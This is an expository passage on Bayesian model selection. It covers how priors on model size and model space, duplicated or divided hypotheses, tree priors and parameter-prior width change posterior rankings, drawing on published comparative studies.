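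Equal weights rank models by marginal likelihood alone, and the top model under them had 15 variables, so the data favoured models smaller than the full one. The Jeffreys prior favoured the full model over a 12-variable model by a factor of 52 billion, which outweighed a Bayes factor in the billions for the smaller model. Under a prior that reduced the full model's prior advantage to about 1.5 billion, a 12-variable model ranked first.

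The full model ranked first but had at most about 20% of the posterior probability, because its probability counts towards the inclusion probability of every variable, and the lowest of those was 0.20.

Berger and colleagues compared eight priors on these data. All eight give equal weight to models of the same size and differ only in how they divide the probability among sizes. As a result, they differ in whether they meet two conditions, weak and strong parsimony. A prior has weak parsimony if the total weight of all models of a given size never increases with size, and strong parsimony if the weight of a single model never increases with size.

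The last column of the table refers to the median-probability model, which consists of the variables with inclusion probabilities of at least one half.

| Prior | How the weight depends on model size | Weak parsimony | Strong parsimony | Variables in highest-probability model | Variables in median-probability model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | Peaks at half the candidates | No | Yes | 15 | 16 |
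| Jeffreys | Same for every size | Yes | No | 47 | 16 |
| Harmonic | Proportional to 1/(1 + d) | Yes | No | 47 | 16 |
| Beta(1, 2) | Falls in a straight line | Yes | No | 12 | 16 |
| Hierarchical beta | Average of Beta(1, b) priors with b unknown | Yes | No | 12 | 16 |
| Half-k | As Jeffreys up to half the candidates, then equal weight per model | Yes | Yes | 12 | 16 |
| Half-p | Inclusion rate uniform from 0 to about one half | Yes | Yes | 12 | 14 |
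| Casella–Moreno–Girón | Average of Poisson distributions, with a mean of about 1.5 variables | Yes | No | 8 | 10 |

The highest-probability model had between 8 and 47 variables, depending on the prior. The median-probability model had 14 to 16 under seven of the priors and 10 under the last, which penalizes large models most. Inclusion probabilities varied even less for the clearest cases. The inclusion probability for having an obese mother was 0.99 under all eight priors. For birth weight, it was between 0.79 and 0.88 under seven of them but 0.46 under the Casella–Moreno–Girón prior.

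Strong parsimony would prevent the full model from winning through its prior weight alone, but it is a severe requirement. With 47 candidate variables, the full model could have no more weight than any single model with 23 variables. There are 16 trillion of those, so its weight could be at most one in 16 trillion. The two priors that pass both tests give practically no weight to any model with more than 34 variables. That does no harm if large models are absurd, but it is a strong assumption if the outcome may have many small causes.

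Another of Berger and colleagues' criteria is whether a variable's prior inclusion probability should fall as the list of candidates grows, and they see a case for both answers. Adding a candidate gives no reason to doubt the rest if every one has a serious scientific rationale, but the probabilities should fall if the analyst is adding junk. The probabilities fall towards zero under the harmonic and Casella–Moreno–Girón priors and level off at 0.22 or more under the other six.

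The paper set out to find a prior that statisticians could recommend for general use, but reports reaching no definitive conclusion. It rejects equal weights, the Jeffreys prior and the Casella–Moreno–Girón prior. It suggests the half-p prior for analysts who want strong parsimony and can accept that large models are all but ruled out, and the harmonic prior for those who want to keep large models but lower the inclusion probabilities as the number of candidates grows. For everyone else, it suggests Beta(1, 2) or its hierarchical version. It suggests the harmonic prior even though this prior also led to the full model being selected in the obesity data.

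### Performance on 14 data sets

We can also judge priors by how well they work instead of by their properties. Porwal and Raftery (2023), in *Effect of Model Space Priors on Statistical Inference with Model Uncertainty*, combined eight priors on models with three parameter priors and tested the combinations on 14 real data sets, which had 14 to 3,116 candidate variables and 40 to 21,263 observations.

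For each data set, they fitted a regression, treated it as the truth, and simulated 100 new sets of outcomes from it. They then measured how well each combination estimated the coefficients, gave intervals for them, and identified the right variables. To measure prediction, they split the real data at random 100 times, each time fitting to three quarters of the data and predicting the rest.

The table shows six of the eight priors, each combined with the parameter prior that did best. Porwal and Raftery scaled the results so that the Jeffreys model prior scores 1. Lower scores are better. The complexity priors divide a model's weight by k, or by k², for each variable it contains.

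| Prior on models | Overall score | Intervals for coefficients | Identifying variables | Point prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Beta-binomial, 7 variables expected | 1.005 | 1.005 | 1.013 | 1.001 |
| Fixed inclusion rate, 7 variables expected | 1.052 | 1.150 | 1.036 | 1.000 |
| Equal weights | 1.200 | 1.400 | 1.165 | 1.179 |
| Complexity, factor k | 1.298 | 2.045 | 1.152 | 1.047 |
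| Complexity, factor k² | 1.787 | 3.652 | 1.444 | 1.255 |

The Jeffreys prior, which Berger and colleagues reject, performed best in Porwal and Raftery's comparison. The two findings are compatible because they concern different conclusions. Porwal and Raftery scored averaged estimates, inclusion probabilities and forecasts, but did not examine which model ranked first. In the obesity data, too, the Jeffreys prior gave unremarkable inclusion probabilities, and only its top-ranked model was absurd. Porwal and Raftery also excluded all models with about as many variables as observations, or more, in the three data sets with many more candidate variables than observations, so the full model could not have ranked first there.

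Equal weights did worse than the Jeffreys prior on every measure. The evidence against the complexity priors is less clear. The milder one predicted better than equal weights did, and its poor overall score comes mostly from its intervals for the coefficients. The study's design may also have lowered its score. Porwal and Raftery simulated data from the largest regression in which every variable was significant at the 5% level, a rule that tends to include many modest effects. Priors that strongly favour small models will miss some of those effects.

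Castillo, Schmidt-Hieber and van der Vaart proved in 2015 that when only a few variables matter, complexity priors recover the truth about as well as any method can. Porwal and Raftery reply that the proof assumes the analyst knows the size of the random errors, which analysts rarely do in practice.

### The case for sparser priors

Other statisticians think that even the Jeffreys prior penalises large models too little. *The matryoshka doll prior* (Womack, Taylor-Rodríguez and Fuentes, 2015; journal version 2025) starts from the models that are hardest to rule out, which contain all the right variables and one useless one. The evidence against such a model grows only as roughly the square root of the number of observations, whereas the evidence against a model that lacks a variable that matters grows exponentially. There are also many of these hard-to-exclude models, one for each useless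 candidate variable.

Suppose the true model has 10 variables, chosen from 1,000 candidate variables. There are then 990 models that add one extra variable to the true model. With equal weights, these models together have 990 times the prior weight of the true model. The Jeffreys prior reduces this ratio to 11, or d + 1 for a true model with d variables. The new ratio doesn't depend on the number of candidates, but it still grows with the size of the true model.

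Womack and colleagues instead fix the ratio between each model's prior weight and the combined prior weight of all the larger models that contain it. They name the prior after Russian nesting dolls. If the analyst requires certain variables, the prior on the remaining choices has the same form as the original, but covers fewer variables. As the number of candidate variables grows, the prior on the number included approaches a Poisson distribution, whose mean is 1 under one of their two recommended settings. That distribution gives a 37% prior probability that no variable matters and only a 0.06% probability that more than five do.

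They simulated data with five real variables, 20 to 100 candidates and 41 to 201 observations. For the example above, the second column of the table gives the prior weight of the models with one extra variable, relative to the true model. The other columns give averages over all their simulations.

| Prior | Prior weight of models with one extra variable | Posterior weight of true model | Posterior weight of top model | Models needed for 95% of the posterior |
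|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys | 11 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 7,704 |
| Beta(1, k) | 5.5 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 732 |
| Matryoshka doll | 1 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 52 |
| Beta(1, k²) | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.77 | 3 |

The number of serious rivals to the leading model thus depends partly on the prior. Two analysts with the same data but different priors would disagree about whether thousands of models remain in contention or only three. A concentrated posterior also doesn't prove that the evidence is strong. Under the Beta(1, k²) prior, the top model had an average weight of 0.77, compared with 0.41 for the true model, because the posterior often concentrated on a model that left out weak but real variables.

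Berger and colleagues object that the matryoshka doll prior is "too sharply decreasing in model size to be labeled objective". By objective they mean a default that includes only as much parsimony as necessary. Womack and Taylor-Rodríguez (2026), in *Bayesian Multiplicity Correction in the Probabilistic Forward Stepwise Framework*, answer that a prior is objective if it follows from a general rule, and that correcting for multiplicity is such a rule. They also derive a second prior by imitating a standard procedure for multiple significance tests, and it has nearly the same Poisson shape.

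Their new simulations have 100 to 1,000 candidates, of which 5 to 40 matter. Only the two Poisson-like priors could concentrate the posterior on the true model. The Jeffreys, harmonic and Beta(1, 2) priors were among the worst performers. This is good evidence about problems in which few candidates matter, but the simulations didn't include problems in which many do.

Ghosh (2025), in *On the Choice of Model Space Priors and Multiplicity Control*, simulated both kinds of problem using regressions for yes-or-no outcomes with 10 or 15 candidate variables. When only two variables mattered, Beta(1, k²) gave the most accurate inclusion probabilities, followed by the matryoshka doll prior, which also did well. Equal weights and the Jeffreys prior included too many noise variables. When most of the variables mattered, such as seven out of ten, equal weights and the Jeffreys prior did best, the matryoshka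 doll prior again came in between, and Beta(1, k²) did worst because it dropped real variables. These were small problems with 25 simulated data sets each, but the reversal is expected because each prior does well when its assumption about the number of relevant variables is roughly right.

### Using knowledge of the inclusion rate

Sometimes researchers know enough to set the prior odds themselves. Berger reports that early studies linking genes to diseases almost never replicated because researchers tested huge numbers of locations in the genome at ordinary significance levels. Some estimates put the replication rate as low as 1%. In 2007 the Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium assumed prior odds of 1 to 100,000 that any given location was associated with a disease. It also assumed that a study would detect a real association half the time.

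With a significance threshold of 5 in 10 million, the odds that a reported association is real are

(1 ÷ 100,000) × (0.5 ÷ 0.0000005) = 10 to 1

The consortium reported 21 associations, and by 2012 other studies had replicated all but one. Equal prior weights would have given every location even odds of an association before the data were considered.

Geneticists have also used the beta-binomial family to express such beliefs. *Fine-mapping of prostate cancer susceptibility loci in a large meta-analysis* uses Beta(1, k) for each region, where k is the number of variants in the region. The prior probability that a region contains any causal variant is then one half, however many variants it has. *A flexible and parallelizable approach to genome‐wide polygenic risk scores* uses Beta(1, λk), where λ sets how sparse the prior is. It recommends trying several values of λ and keeping the one that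 predicts best on separate data.

Without such knowledge, the studies agree on little except that equal weights are a weak choice when there are many candidates and few of them matter. Porwal and Raftery provide good evidence for using the Jeffreys prior when an analyst needs averaged forecasts or inclusion probabilities. An analyst who needs to name a single model should at least check whether the top model ranks first because prior weight rises for models that include more than half the candidates.

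All of these rules set a model's prior weight by counting its variables. If an analyst adds a second measure of schooling that is almost identical to the first, it counts as a new candidate variable like any other.

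## How dividing or duplicating hypotheses moves the weight

Suppose the economist in the schooling and trade example adds a second measure of trade that is nearly identical to the first, which increases the number of models from four to eight. The regression can now include trade through either measure or both. These three options make practically the same predictions, so assume they give the data the same probability. With equal prior weights on all eight models, the probability that trade in some form belongs in the regression rises from 0.57 to 0.80, although the economist has learned nothing new about trade.

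The change comes from the prior probability that trade belongs in the model in some form, which rose from 1/2 to 3/4. Duplicating schooling would raise its prior probability by the same amount, but its posterior probability only from 0.97 to 0.99, because the data already support schooling strongly. The inclusion probability of each trade measure falls slightly, from 0.57 to 0.53, so an economist who looked only at those figures would miss the rise in trade's overall probability.

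In general, listing a hypothesis c times changes its total posterior weight exactly as multiplying its prior weight by c would.

### The principle of indifference

Equal weighting applies the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no reason to favour one over another. John Maynard Keynes gave the principle its name in 1921. The classic objection is that the result depends on how one divides the possibilities. Someone who knows nothing about the colour of a book may list red and not red, which gives red a probability of 1/2. Listing red, blue, black and any other colour gives it 1/4. Philosophers call such a division a partition, and the problem partition dependence.

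Sometimes knowledge of how a process works favours one partition. When a coin is tossed twice, its symmetry makes the four sequences of heads and tails equally probable, so exactly one head has a probability of 1/2. That probability would be 1/3 if zero, one and two heads were treated as equally probable. An economist has no comparable knowledge for deciding whether two measures of trade should count as one possibility or two.

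The problem also arises for continuous quantities. Zwickl and Holder (2004), in *Model Parameterization, Prior Distributions, and the General Time-Reversible Model in Bayesian Phylogenetics*, give an example from the study of DNA. Substitutions of one DNA letter for another are either transitions, of which there are four types, or transversions, of which there are eight. Biologists can describe their frequencies by the ratio of the transition rate to the transversion rate. If every ratio from 0 to 50 is equally probable, the prior probability that transitions have the higher rate is 98%. If biologists instead use the proportion of all substitutions that are transitions, and every proportion from 0 to 1 is equally probable, that prior probability is two thirds.

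Until version 3.0b4, the tree-building program MrBayes by default used a uniform prior on the ratios of five substitution rates to a sixth. With an upper limit of 100, this prior gives each of the five rates a 99% probability of exceeding the sixth. One remedy, which Jeffreys proposed in 1946, is to set the prior according to how quickly the model's predictions change as the parameter changes. This gives the same result whether the parameter is expressed as a ratio or a proportion.

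Chipman (1994), in *Bayesian Variable Selection with Related Predictors*, tested the effect of splitting up the claim that a factor with five categories, such as the supplier of a component, affects an outcome. A regression represents such a factor with four yes-or-no variables. If each variable has an independent prior probability of 1/2 of mattering, the prior probability that at least one matters is 15/16, or 0.94. Chipman simulated data in which the factor had no effect. The posterior probability that at least one variable mattered was 0.80 with little noise and 0.92 with more. When Chipman instead treated the four variables as one group with a prior probability of 1/2, those posterior probabilities were 0.07 and 0.29.

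The prior explains only part of this difference. Applying the same Bayes factors to a group with a prior probability of 0.94 would give a posterior probability of about 0.5 with little noise and 0.86 with more. With little noise, much of the gap remains because the analysis can pick whichever separate variable happens to match the noise, while the data have to support all four at once when they are grouped. These results come from one simulated data set at each noise level, but they show that splitting a claim can turn evidence against it into apparent support.

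### Ten copies of one variable

George (2010), in *Dilution Priors*, describes an extreme case of duplication in variable selection. One variable is unrelated to all the others, which are near copies of each other. With ten copies there are 11 candidate variables and 2,048 models. But any set of copies has about the same effect as any other, so there are really only four possibilities:

- no variables (1 model)
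- the first variable alone (1 model)
- one or more copies, without the first variable (1,023 models)
- the first variable with one or more copies (1,023 models)

Suppose a model can include any subset of eleven variables, and the last ten are copies of one another. Equal weights on all 2048 models give the model with only the first variable a prior probability of 1/2048. Treating the copies as one variable leaves four models and gives it 1/4, which is 512 times as much. Each further copy halves the probability under the first method and leaves it unchanged under the second.

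Suppose the outcome depends only on the first variable. The data rule out every model without it, and favour the correct model by a factor of 10 over each model that also contains copies. With equal prior weights, the correct model has a posterior weight of 10 ÷ (10 + 1,023), or about 1%. It still ranks first, since each of its rivals has about 0.1%, but the analyst would report a 99% probability that the copies matter. Treating the copies as one variable raises the correct model's posterior weight to 10/11, or about 91%.

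The correction for the number of candidate variables, discussed in the previous section, doesn't solve this problem. With ten copies, the Jeffreys model prior gives the model with only the first variable a weight of 1/132, which is better than 1/2048. With 100 copies, the weight falls to about 1/10,000.

### Three ways to construct a dilution prior

George uses the term "dilution prior" for a prior that makes near-duplicates share their weight. Such a prior is meant to give equal probability to neighbourhoods of similar models instead of to individual models. In some problems, dilution happens naturally. A decision tree, for example, predicts an outcome by repeatedly splitting the data on one variable at a time. Chipman, George and McCulloch built a prior on such trees by choosing the variable for each split at random and then choosing the split point. If one variable has 100 possible split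 points and another has one, each of the 100 gets a hundredth of the weight of the other variable's single split.

Regressions need a more deliberate construction, and George suggests three. One uses imaginary data. The analyst draws the number of variables from a chosen prior, generates an outcome that is pure noise, and finds the model of that size that fits the noise best. A model's prior weight is the proportion of draws in which it fits best. Geometrically, the noise points in a random direction, and each model's weight is the area of the region of directions closest to it, so near-duplicates have to share a region. If there are three one-variable models, one for an unrelated variable and two for copies of another, the unrelated variable fits best half the time and each copy a quarter of the time. Three unrelated variables would each fit best a third of the time. The method takes a lot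 of computation because it has to consider every model in the space.

Another prior penalises collinearity, which is overlap among the variables within a model. The analyst multiplies the model's usual prior weight by the determinant of the variables' correlation matrix, or by the determinant's square root. The determinant is 1 when the variables are uncorrelated and approaches 0 as they become redundant. For two variables with correlation r it is 1 − r², so a model containing two measures with a correlation of 0.99 keeps about 2% of its usual weight under the determinant version. This is quick to compute, but it doesn't penalise two models that each contain only one of those measures, even though they are practically the same model.

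The last construction applies to any models between which we can define a distance, such as how much their predictions differ. Each model's weight is proportional to the sum of its distances from all the others, so three models at equal distances from each other get 1/3 each. If the third model then moves towards the second until they coincide, the sums of distances are in the ratio 2 : 1 : 1, and the weights become 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

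The table applies each rule to George's case of ten copies, assuming that the copies are exact. The row for distances also assumes that the four groups of models are equally far apart, and the row for imaginary data also assumes that every number of variables is equally probable.

| Prior | Weight of the model with only the first variable |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1/2048 |
| Distances between models | about 1/1026 |
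| Jeffreys | 1/132 |
| Imaginary data | 1/24 |
| Collinearity penalty | 1/22 |
| Copies treated as one variable | 1/4 |

None of the three constructions comes close to 1/4. The distance rule, which works perfectly for three models, does little better here than equal weights, because a model in one of the two large groups of duplicates is far from the thousand or so models in the other, and its distances still add up to a large number. The collinearity penalty eliminates every model with two or more copies, but still counts the ten single copies separately. George presents the constructions as outlines and expects better ones to be needed. When an analyst knows which variables are duplicates, merging them is simpler and works better.

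George argues that dilution priors help when an analyst averages over the whole model space or searches it at random, because otherwise many similar bad models can outweigh a good model that has no near neighbours. But he considers them inappropriate for comparing two models directly, because the models' relative strength should not depend on whether someone also considers a third. In the three-model case, the prior odds between the first model and the second changed from 1:1 to 2:1 only because the third resembled the second. George prefers Bayes factors for direct comparisons.

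This matters for rankings, which compare hypotheses directly. A dilution prior can lower a hypothesis's rank because someone proposed a close variant of it. That is reasonable if the variant is a rewording and the ranking is meant to show which broad explanation is most probable. It is harder to justify if the two hypotheses describe different mechanisms that happen to make similar predictions. Each may then have its own scientific support, and similar predictions are no reason to halve their prior weights.

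### The same null hypothesis at 0.86 and 0.97

Partition dependence also affects analyses with only two or three hypotheses and no duplicates. In *Prior Probabilities for Constrained Hypotheses*, Mulder (2026) illustrates this with an experiment that measured how much discrimination 152 people thought a female job applicant had suffered. The question is whether this perception depends on feminist identification and stigma consciousness (the expectation of being judged by stereotypes). Both estimated effects were positive but small relative to their uncertainty.

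One analyst compares three hypotheses: neither trait has an effect, both effects are positive with the first larger, or something else is true. Another compares only two: neither trait has an effect, or at least one does. Each analyst gives their hypotheses equal prior weights. The first reports a probability of 0.86 that neither trait has an effect, and the second reports 0.97, although both use the same data and parameter prior.

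The reason is that the ordering (both effects positive, the first larger) covers only about 10% of the parameter prior, but Mulder's figures imply that the data are about four times as probable under it as under the undivided alternative. When the alternative is a single hypothesis, the ordering gets a tenth of that hypothesis's prior weight. The first analyst lists the ordering separately and gives it a third of the total, which also raises the combined prior weight of the alternatives from 1/2 to 2/3. Together, the two changes reduce the posterior odds in favour of no effect from about 29:1 to about 6:1.

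The results also conflict because the first analyst gives the ordering a probability of 0.12, while the second gives the hypothesis that there is some effect a probability of 0.03. The ordering can be true only if there is some effect, so it cannot be the more probable of the two. With another common parameter prior, the conflict is worse, at 0.46 against 0.19. Each analyst's probabilities are consistent on their own. They conflict with each other because the analysts started from different beliefs, even though both used what looks like the same neutral rule.

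Mulder compares this to the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge that a woman is more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. One explanation is that people are judging how well the evidence supports each description, and evidence can support a specific description more than a general one. Bayes factors measure this kind of support. With equal prior weights, the posterior odds equal the Bayes factors, so they can also favor a specific hypothesis over a general one that includes it.

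Mulder reports an earlier example by Hal Stern, which involves a comparison of four group averages. The hypothesis that the averages increase from the first group to the fourth had a posterior probability of 0.80, which fell to 0.31 when Stern added more of the possible orderings in 2005. With equal prior weights, these figures imply that the added orderings together had about twice the marginal likelihood of the original favourite. The favourite's odds against each of its earlier rivals did not change. Four averages can come in 24 orders, so a study that tests only a few of them can report a high probability mainly because it omits the rest.

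### Deriving the weights from a single prior

Stern proposed starting from one prior over all the parameters and reporting how much of the posterior satisfies each hypothesis. The probabilities then cannot depend on how the analyst groups the possibilities. But a continuous distribution gives zero probability to any exact value, so this method cannot test a hypothesis that an effect is exactly zero.

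Mulder's complexity-induced prior extends the idea to exact hypotheses. For the discrimination experiment, the steps are as follows.

1. The analyst lists the exact claims that are plausible, here that the first effect is zero and that the second is zero. Combining them gives four cases: both effects are zero, only the first is, only the second is, or neither is.
2. Each case gets a prior weight according to the number of parameters it removes, as in variable selection. With an even chance of each effect being zero, every case gets 1/4. The analyst can instead treat that chance as unknown, which corrects for the number of exact claims.
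3. Within a case, the weight of an inequality is the share of the parameter prior that satisfies it. Mulder calls this share its relative complexity. The ordering has a share of 0.102 within the case where neither effect is zero.
4. The weight of each hypothesis is the sum of its parts. No effect gets 0.25, the ordering gets 0.25 × 0.102, or about 0.026, and everything else gets 0.724.

The posterior probability of the ordering is then the posterior weight of its case multiplied by the share of that case's posterior distribution that satisfies the ordering. The table compares these results with those from equal weights.

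| Prior weights | Alternatives listed | No effect | The ordering | Some effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Two | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Equal | One | 0.97 | Not listed | 0.03 |
| Complexity-induced | Two | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.38 |
| Complexity-induced | One | 0.62 | Not listed | 0.38 |

The probability of no effect is now 0.62 whether or not the analyst divides the alternative. More generally, dividing a hypothesis by inequalities leaves the probabilities of the others unchanged, the probabilities of the parts add up to that of the whole, and no hypothesis can be more probable than one that contains it. An analyst can choose the division after seeing the data without affecting the probability of no effect, although this can bias conclusions about which alternative is true. A test of a few chosen hypotheses also agrees with a search through all the models if both use the same exact claims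 and priors.

In exchange, a correct directional prediction no longer counts against the hypothesis of no effect. Correctly predicting the order of four interchangeable averages can give a Bayes factor of up to 24 against a hypothesis that leaves the order open. But the ordering's prior weight is also 24 times smaller, so the two cancel. Klugkist and colleagues objected to Stern's proposal in 2005 partly for this reason, and Mulder recommended equal weights in 2014 on the same grounds. Researchers who risk a precise prediction may reasonably want credit for it. Mulder now suggests reporting the Bayes factors alongside the probabilities, so that the credit remains visible, and using other weights when researchers have prior knowledge about the direction.

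The choice of prior matters less when the evidence is strong. Mulder also analysed the attitudes of 1,605 people in Germany towards immigrants. The hypothesis that education and social class both have positive effects, and that education has the larger one, had a posterior probability of 0.99 with equal weights and 0.82 with the complexity-induced prior, so it ranked first either way.

The complexity-induced prior leaves some partition dependence, because the result still depends on the list of exact claims. If the analyst in the discrimination study also considered it plausible that the two effects were equal, there would be five cases, and the prior weight of each case in which exactly one effect is zero would fall from 1/4 to 1/6. This matters because those two cases hold nearly all of the 0.38 probability of some effect. The result also depends on the parameter prior. With the other common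 choice, the probability of no effect is 0.43 instead of 0.62, again regardless of how the analyst divides the alternative.

### Equal weights on evolutionary trees

Biologists who reconstruct the descent of species face partition dependence on a much larger scale. Each hypothesis is a tree that shows which species are most closely related. With three species there is only one possible tree, if it does not show where the common ancestor lies, and it has three branches. A fourth species can join any of these, which creates two more branches, so a fifth has five places to join. For n species, the number of trees is therefore

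1 × 3 × 5 × … × (2n − 5)

This gives 2,027,025 trees for ten species and about 2.2 × 10²⁰ for 20. Equal weights on all trees were a common choice, and they look neutral. But biologists usually want to know whether certain species form a group, and many trees contain any given group. Cutting one branch of a tree divides the species into two sets. The number of trees that contain a particular division into sets of m and n species is the number of ways to arrange one set multiplied by the number of ways to arrange the other. The prior probability of the division is therefore

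[1 × 3 × … × (2m − 3)] × [1 × 3 × … × (2n − 3)] ÷ [1 × 3 × … × (2(m + n) − 5)]

In an example from Lewis's (2026) university course on evolutionary trees, the prior probability that a tree separates two particular species from eight others is 0.067. In the table, the probability falls as the two sets become more equal in size.

| Species in the smaller set | Prior probability, 10 species | Prior probability, 20 species |
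|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 15 | 1 in 35 |
| 3 | 1 in 65 | 1 in 385 |
| 5 | 1 in 184 | 1 in 9,889 |
| 10 | – | 1 in 187,000 |

With 20 species, the prior probability of separating a particular pair from the rest is more than 5,000 times that of a particular division into two sets of ten. Pickett and Randle pointed out this pattern in 2005 and argued that it carried over into the posterior probabilities that biologists report for clades, groups consisting of an ancestor and all its descendants.

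Mike Steel and Kurt Pickett showed in 2006 that no other prior on trees could make all these divisions equally probable. Ten species allow 501 divisions in which both sets have at least two members. A tree in which every fork has two branches contains exactly seven of them, so if all the divisions were equally probable, each would have probability 7/501. Of the 501 divisions, 45 separate a pair from the rest, so a tree would contain 45 × 7/501, or about 0.63, of these on average. But every such tree contains at least two. The same contradiction arises for any number of species from six upwards. A biologist therefore cannot be indifferent both between trees and between groups.

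Defenders of the Bayesian method replied that the prior might not cause the pattern in reported results. Brandley, Leaché and colleagues (2006), in *Are Unequal Clade Priors Problematic for Bayesian Phylogenetics?*, accepted that the method would remain controversial until biologists were convinced that supposedly uninformative priors do not affect results in unexpected ways. But Pickett and Randle had themselves found that medium-sized groups also get less support under methods that use no priors and instead judge a group by how often it reappears when the analyst resamples the data. Chemisquy and Prevosti (2013), in *Evaluating the clade size effect in alternative measures of branch support*, recount that Pickett and Randle attributed the effect to priors in Bayesian analyses and to noise in the others, while Brandley's team argued for a single mechanism. In later simulations, that team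 found Bayesian analyses the least affected.

Chemisquy and Prevosti tested 50 real data sets without using Bayesian methods. In one of their tests, support measured by resampling depended significantly on group size in 16 data sets. When they instead measured support by counting the extra evolutionary changes a tree would need if the group were not real, it depended significantly on group size in only four. This is good evidence that priors are not the only cause of this dependence.

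It does not show that the prior is harmless, however. Brandley's team favoured the explanation that noisy data in effect bring random trees into the calculation. Few trees contain any particular medium-sized group, so such groups are rare among random trees and have low prior probability under equal weights. When the data are uninformative, a Bayesian analysis returns probabilities close to the prior. With 20 species, a particular pair needs about 5 bits of evidence to reach even odds, while a particular division into two sets of ten needs more than 17. Long DNA sequences with a clear signal can easily supply either amount, so the difference matters mainly for groups on which the data are weak or contradictory.

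Wheeler and Pickett argued in 2008 that biologists should compare whole trees instead of reporting probabilities for clades, partly because of these unequal priors. A 2009 reply in the same journal, *Choice of topology estimators in Bayesian phylogenetic analysis*, rejected the argument as based on errors of interpretation. Comparing whole trees avoids unequal prior weights, but with 10²⁰ possible trees, even the best one may have a tiny posterior probability, and biologists often want to know the probability of a clade.

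Another response is to replace equal weights with a prior based on how species arise. The Yule prior assumes that every existing species is equally likely to be the next to split in two. *The Effect of Nonreversibility on Inferring Rooted Phylogenies* explains that this makes the possible sizes of the two oldest lineages equally or almost equally probable. With five species, there are 105 trees that show the common ancestor. The first split separates one species from the other four in 75 of them, and two from three in the other 30. Equal weights give these two kinds of split probabilities of 71% and 29%, while the Yule prior gives each 50%. As in a dilution prior, the 75 trees share a fixed amount of weight.

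Bouckaert (2021) explains in *Uniform tree priors* why the standard interface to BEAST 2, a program for estimating dated trees, offers the Yule prior but no uniform one. Bouckaert thinks a uniform prior "does not make a lot of sense". The Yule prior may also be wrong, since some lineages split much faster than others, but it makes an assumption about evolution that biologists can test against what they know of how species form.

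## How priors inside each hypothesis change the ranking

Two analysts who assign the same prior weights to the same hypotheses can still rank them differently if they choose different priors for the parameters within each hypothesis. This is because a hypothesis's marginal likelihood depends on how widely its parameter prior is spread as well as on how well the hypothesis can fit the data.

### The Lindley–Bartlett effect

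Suppose an analyst wants to know whether an effect is exactly zero. Under one hypothesis it is. Under the other its size is unknown, and the analyst gives it a normal parameter prior centred on zero. The data produce an estimate that lies z standard errors from zero, where a standard error is the typical size of the random error in the estimate. If the standard deviation of the prior is v standard errors, the Bayes factor in favour of an effect is

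BF = (1 ÷ √(1 + v²)) × exp((z² ÷ 2) × v² ÷ (1 + v²))

The exponential term is the gain in fit from allowing the effect to differ from zero. As the prior widens, this term levels off at exp(z²/2). The other term keeps falling, roughly in proportion to 1/v, because a wider prior leaves less probability near the values that fit. The table gives the results for an estimate three standard errors from zero, and its last column assumes equal prior weights.

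| Width of prior (v) | Estimated effect, if there is one (in standard errors) | Bayes factor for an effect | Posterior probability of an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 6.7 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 2.70 | 18 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 2.97 | 8.6 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.00 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 3.00 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

Widening the prior from 10 to 1,000 standard errors changes the estimated effect by 1% but divides the Bayes factor by 95. The two priors are therefore interchangeable for estimating the size of the effect, but they give opposite answers about whether there is an effect.

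This is called the Lindley–Bartlett effect, after Dennis Lindley and Maurice Bartlett, who each wrote about it in 1957. *Joint Specification of Model Space and Parameter Space Prior Distributions* (Dellaportas, Forster and Ntzoufras, 2012) gives the general version. Once the parameter priors are wide, making them c times wider divides the marginal likelihood of a hypothesis with d parameters by about c^d. Making them ten times wider therefore divides the marginal likelihood by about 10 for a hypothesis with one parameter, and by about 100,000 for a hypothesis with five. If the priors keep widening, the simplest hypothesis eventually ranks first whatever the data are.

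A flat prior over an infinite range has no definite height, because any constant multiple of it is equally flat. *Mixtures of g Priors for Bayesian Variable Selection* (Liang, Paulo and colleagues, 2008) explains that this arbitrary constant cancels when an analyst estimates parameters within one model, but remains in the Bayes factor between two models. When comparing models, analysts can safely use flat priors only for quantities that all the models share, such as the intercept of a regression.

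The penalty for width is reasonable when the width expresses a real belief. A theory that allows effects of up to 1,000 standard errors predicts poorly if the effect turns out to be three. But analysts often choose very wide priors to express ignorance, and then the penalty depends on a number nobody thought about. Eicher, Papageorgiou and Raftery (2011), in *Default Priors and Predictive Performance in Bayesian Model Averaging*, recommend a prior that is wide enough to be nearly flat over the values that fit the data, but no wider. This recommendation rules out the extremes in the table but still leaves a good deal of choice.

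If a hypothesis has one parameter, making that parameter's prior c times wider has about the same effect on the hypothesis's posterior odds as dividing its prior weight by c, so the earlier results on reversals also apply here. In the normal model with a thousand hypotheses, a factor of 1.7 was enough to close the expected gap between the top two. If the leader has one more parameter than the runner-up, widening every parameter prior by that factor would also close it.

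### The g-prior and the cost of an extra variable

Nobody can choose a separate width for every coefficient in two trillion regressions, so economists usually set all the widths with a single number. The most common way to do this is the g-prior, which Arnold Zellner proposed in 1986. In the notation of Ley and Steel, it gives the coefficients β of a regression with variables Z the distribution

β ~ N(0, σ² (g Z′Z)⁻¹)

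where σ² is the variance of the random errors. Without a prior, the usual least-squares estimates of β have the variance σ² (Z′Z)⁻¹, so the g-prior has the same shape and 1/g times the variance. Here g is a precision, the inverse of a variance, and a smaller g means a wider prior. Many other papers, including that of Liang and colleagues, use g for the inverse of this number.

Two values of g are popular. With n observations, g = 1/n gives the prior about as much information as a single observation. With k candidate variables, g = 1/k² follows a criterion that Dean Foster and Edward George proposed in 1994 to account for the number of candidates. The choice hardly matters within any one regression, because the g-prior multiplies the least-squares estimates by 1/(1 + g). In the growth data, with 72 countries and 41 candidates, this shrinks the estimates by 1.4% if g = 1/n and by 0.06% if g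 = 1/k².

Between regressions the choice matters much more. Let R² be the share of the variation in growth that a regression accounts for. The Bayes factor for a regression with d₁ variables against one with d₂ is

BF = (g ÷ (1 + g))^((d₁ − d₂)/2) × ((1 + g − R₂²) ÷ (1 + g − R₁²))^((n − 1)/2)

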